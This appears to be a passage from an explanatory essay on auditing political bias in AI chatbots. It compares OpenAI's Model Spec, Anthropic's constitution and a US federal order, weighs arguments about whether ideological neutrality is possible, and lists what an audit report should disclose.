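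One source is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganized the spec in October 2026. The spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. An earlier version, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, explicitly embraced intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

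Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, focuses more on the model's default behavior. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Operators can change these defaults within limits.

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

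In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on implementing the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain basic documentation from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report problems. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement procedures. An auditor working for an agency should start from the terms of its contract, because agencies can ask for more than the minimum.

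The table applies the three standards to Answer B, which defended a rent cap as protection for established families. The verdicts are inferences from the published principles.

| Standard | What the auditor would check | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Whether the shift follows from what people intended | Easier to defend if the operator wanted this outlook than if it is a side effect; hiding it from users raises questions of transparency |
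| Anthropic's constitution | Whether the operator chose to change the balanced default | Possibly acceptable as a deliberate choice, but a failure as a default |
| US federal order | Whether the developer built in a judgment that users neither asked for nor can readily see | A likely violation if the developer wrote and hid the prompt; less clear if another company did |

All three standards depend on facts that auditors can't learn by comparing answers, such as who wrote the prompt, what they wanted, and whether users could see it.

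### Whether neutrality is possible

Buyl and colleagues doubt that a model can be ideologically neutral. They cite the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci for the view that neutrality has no clear definition and may even be harmful. They also cite Chantal Mouffe, who wants a democracy in which opposing viewpoints compete openly. Therefore, they compare models with each other and decline to call any neutral.

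They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The main axis of difference, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. The descriptions varied with the language of the prompt and the region of the model's developer. American models prompted in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more positive about many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

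These differences show that the models can't all be neutral, but not that neutrality is impossible. The conceptual part of the argument is stronger. The federal order, for example, names only diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. Someone with different politics would have chosen another example, so deciding what counts as ideological is a political choice. Aldahoul and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about measurement and avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from a neutral point that nobody has defined.

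One reply is that a model can treat named groups more or less equally even if no answer is neutral in every respect. The companies' bias tests rely on this idea when they compare how well a model helps opposing sides. Tam's results offer some support, since Llama 3.1 8B gave balanced summaries when it could answer political prompts freely. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean found in other studies may come partly from making models choose between fixed options.

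Buyl and colleagues could answer that someone still has to choose which sides to include and how to describe them. A summary could give equal space to supporters and opponents of a rent cap but still be one-sided about what security means, because it presents both as defenders of established residents.

Competition between viewpoints works only if people encounter several of them. Someone who uses a single chatbot doesn't benefit from the variety among 19 models, so balance within each model still matters.

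The argument that neutrality is ill-posed is a good reason not to treat a model's baseline as neutral. It is a weaker objection to a limited standard, such as giving tenants and owners equally careful advice. An auditor can test that standard as long as the report names the groups and explains why treating them equally matters.

### What an audit report should disclose

Bućan and colleagues recommend reporting how far prompts can move a model, whether it moves equally in opposite directions, when stronger prompts stop having more effect, and how many refusals remain whatever the prompt. A report on a configuration shift should also disclose:

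- the full text of every prompt, the model version, the settings and the dates
- who wrote the tested prompt, what they say it was for, and whether users could see it
- what independent readers thought the prompt requested
- results for each topic, with the topics that the prompt mentioned listed separately
- results for summaries, advice and factual questions, and after removal of the prompt
- the noise floor, the number of refusals and every comparison the auditor ran
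- the codebook, the agreement between coders, and which people or models did the coding
- typical answers from each condition, including some that don't fit the conclusion
- who paid for the audit, which standard the auditor applied, and who chose it.

The report should put the finding and the judgment in separate parts, so that someone who rejects the standard behind the judgment can still check the finding. For example, the finding might be that belonging became a main reason in answers on six of eight topics, four of which the prompt did not mention. The judgment might be that this breaks the city's rule that its chatbot must treat new and established residents equally.
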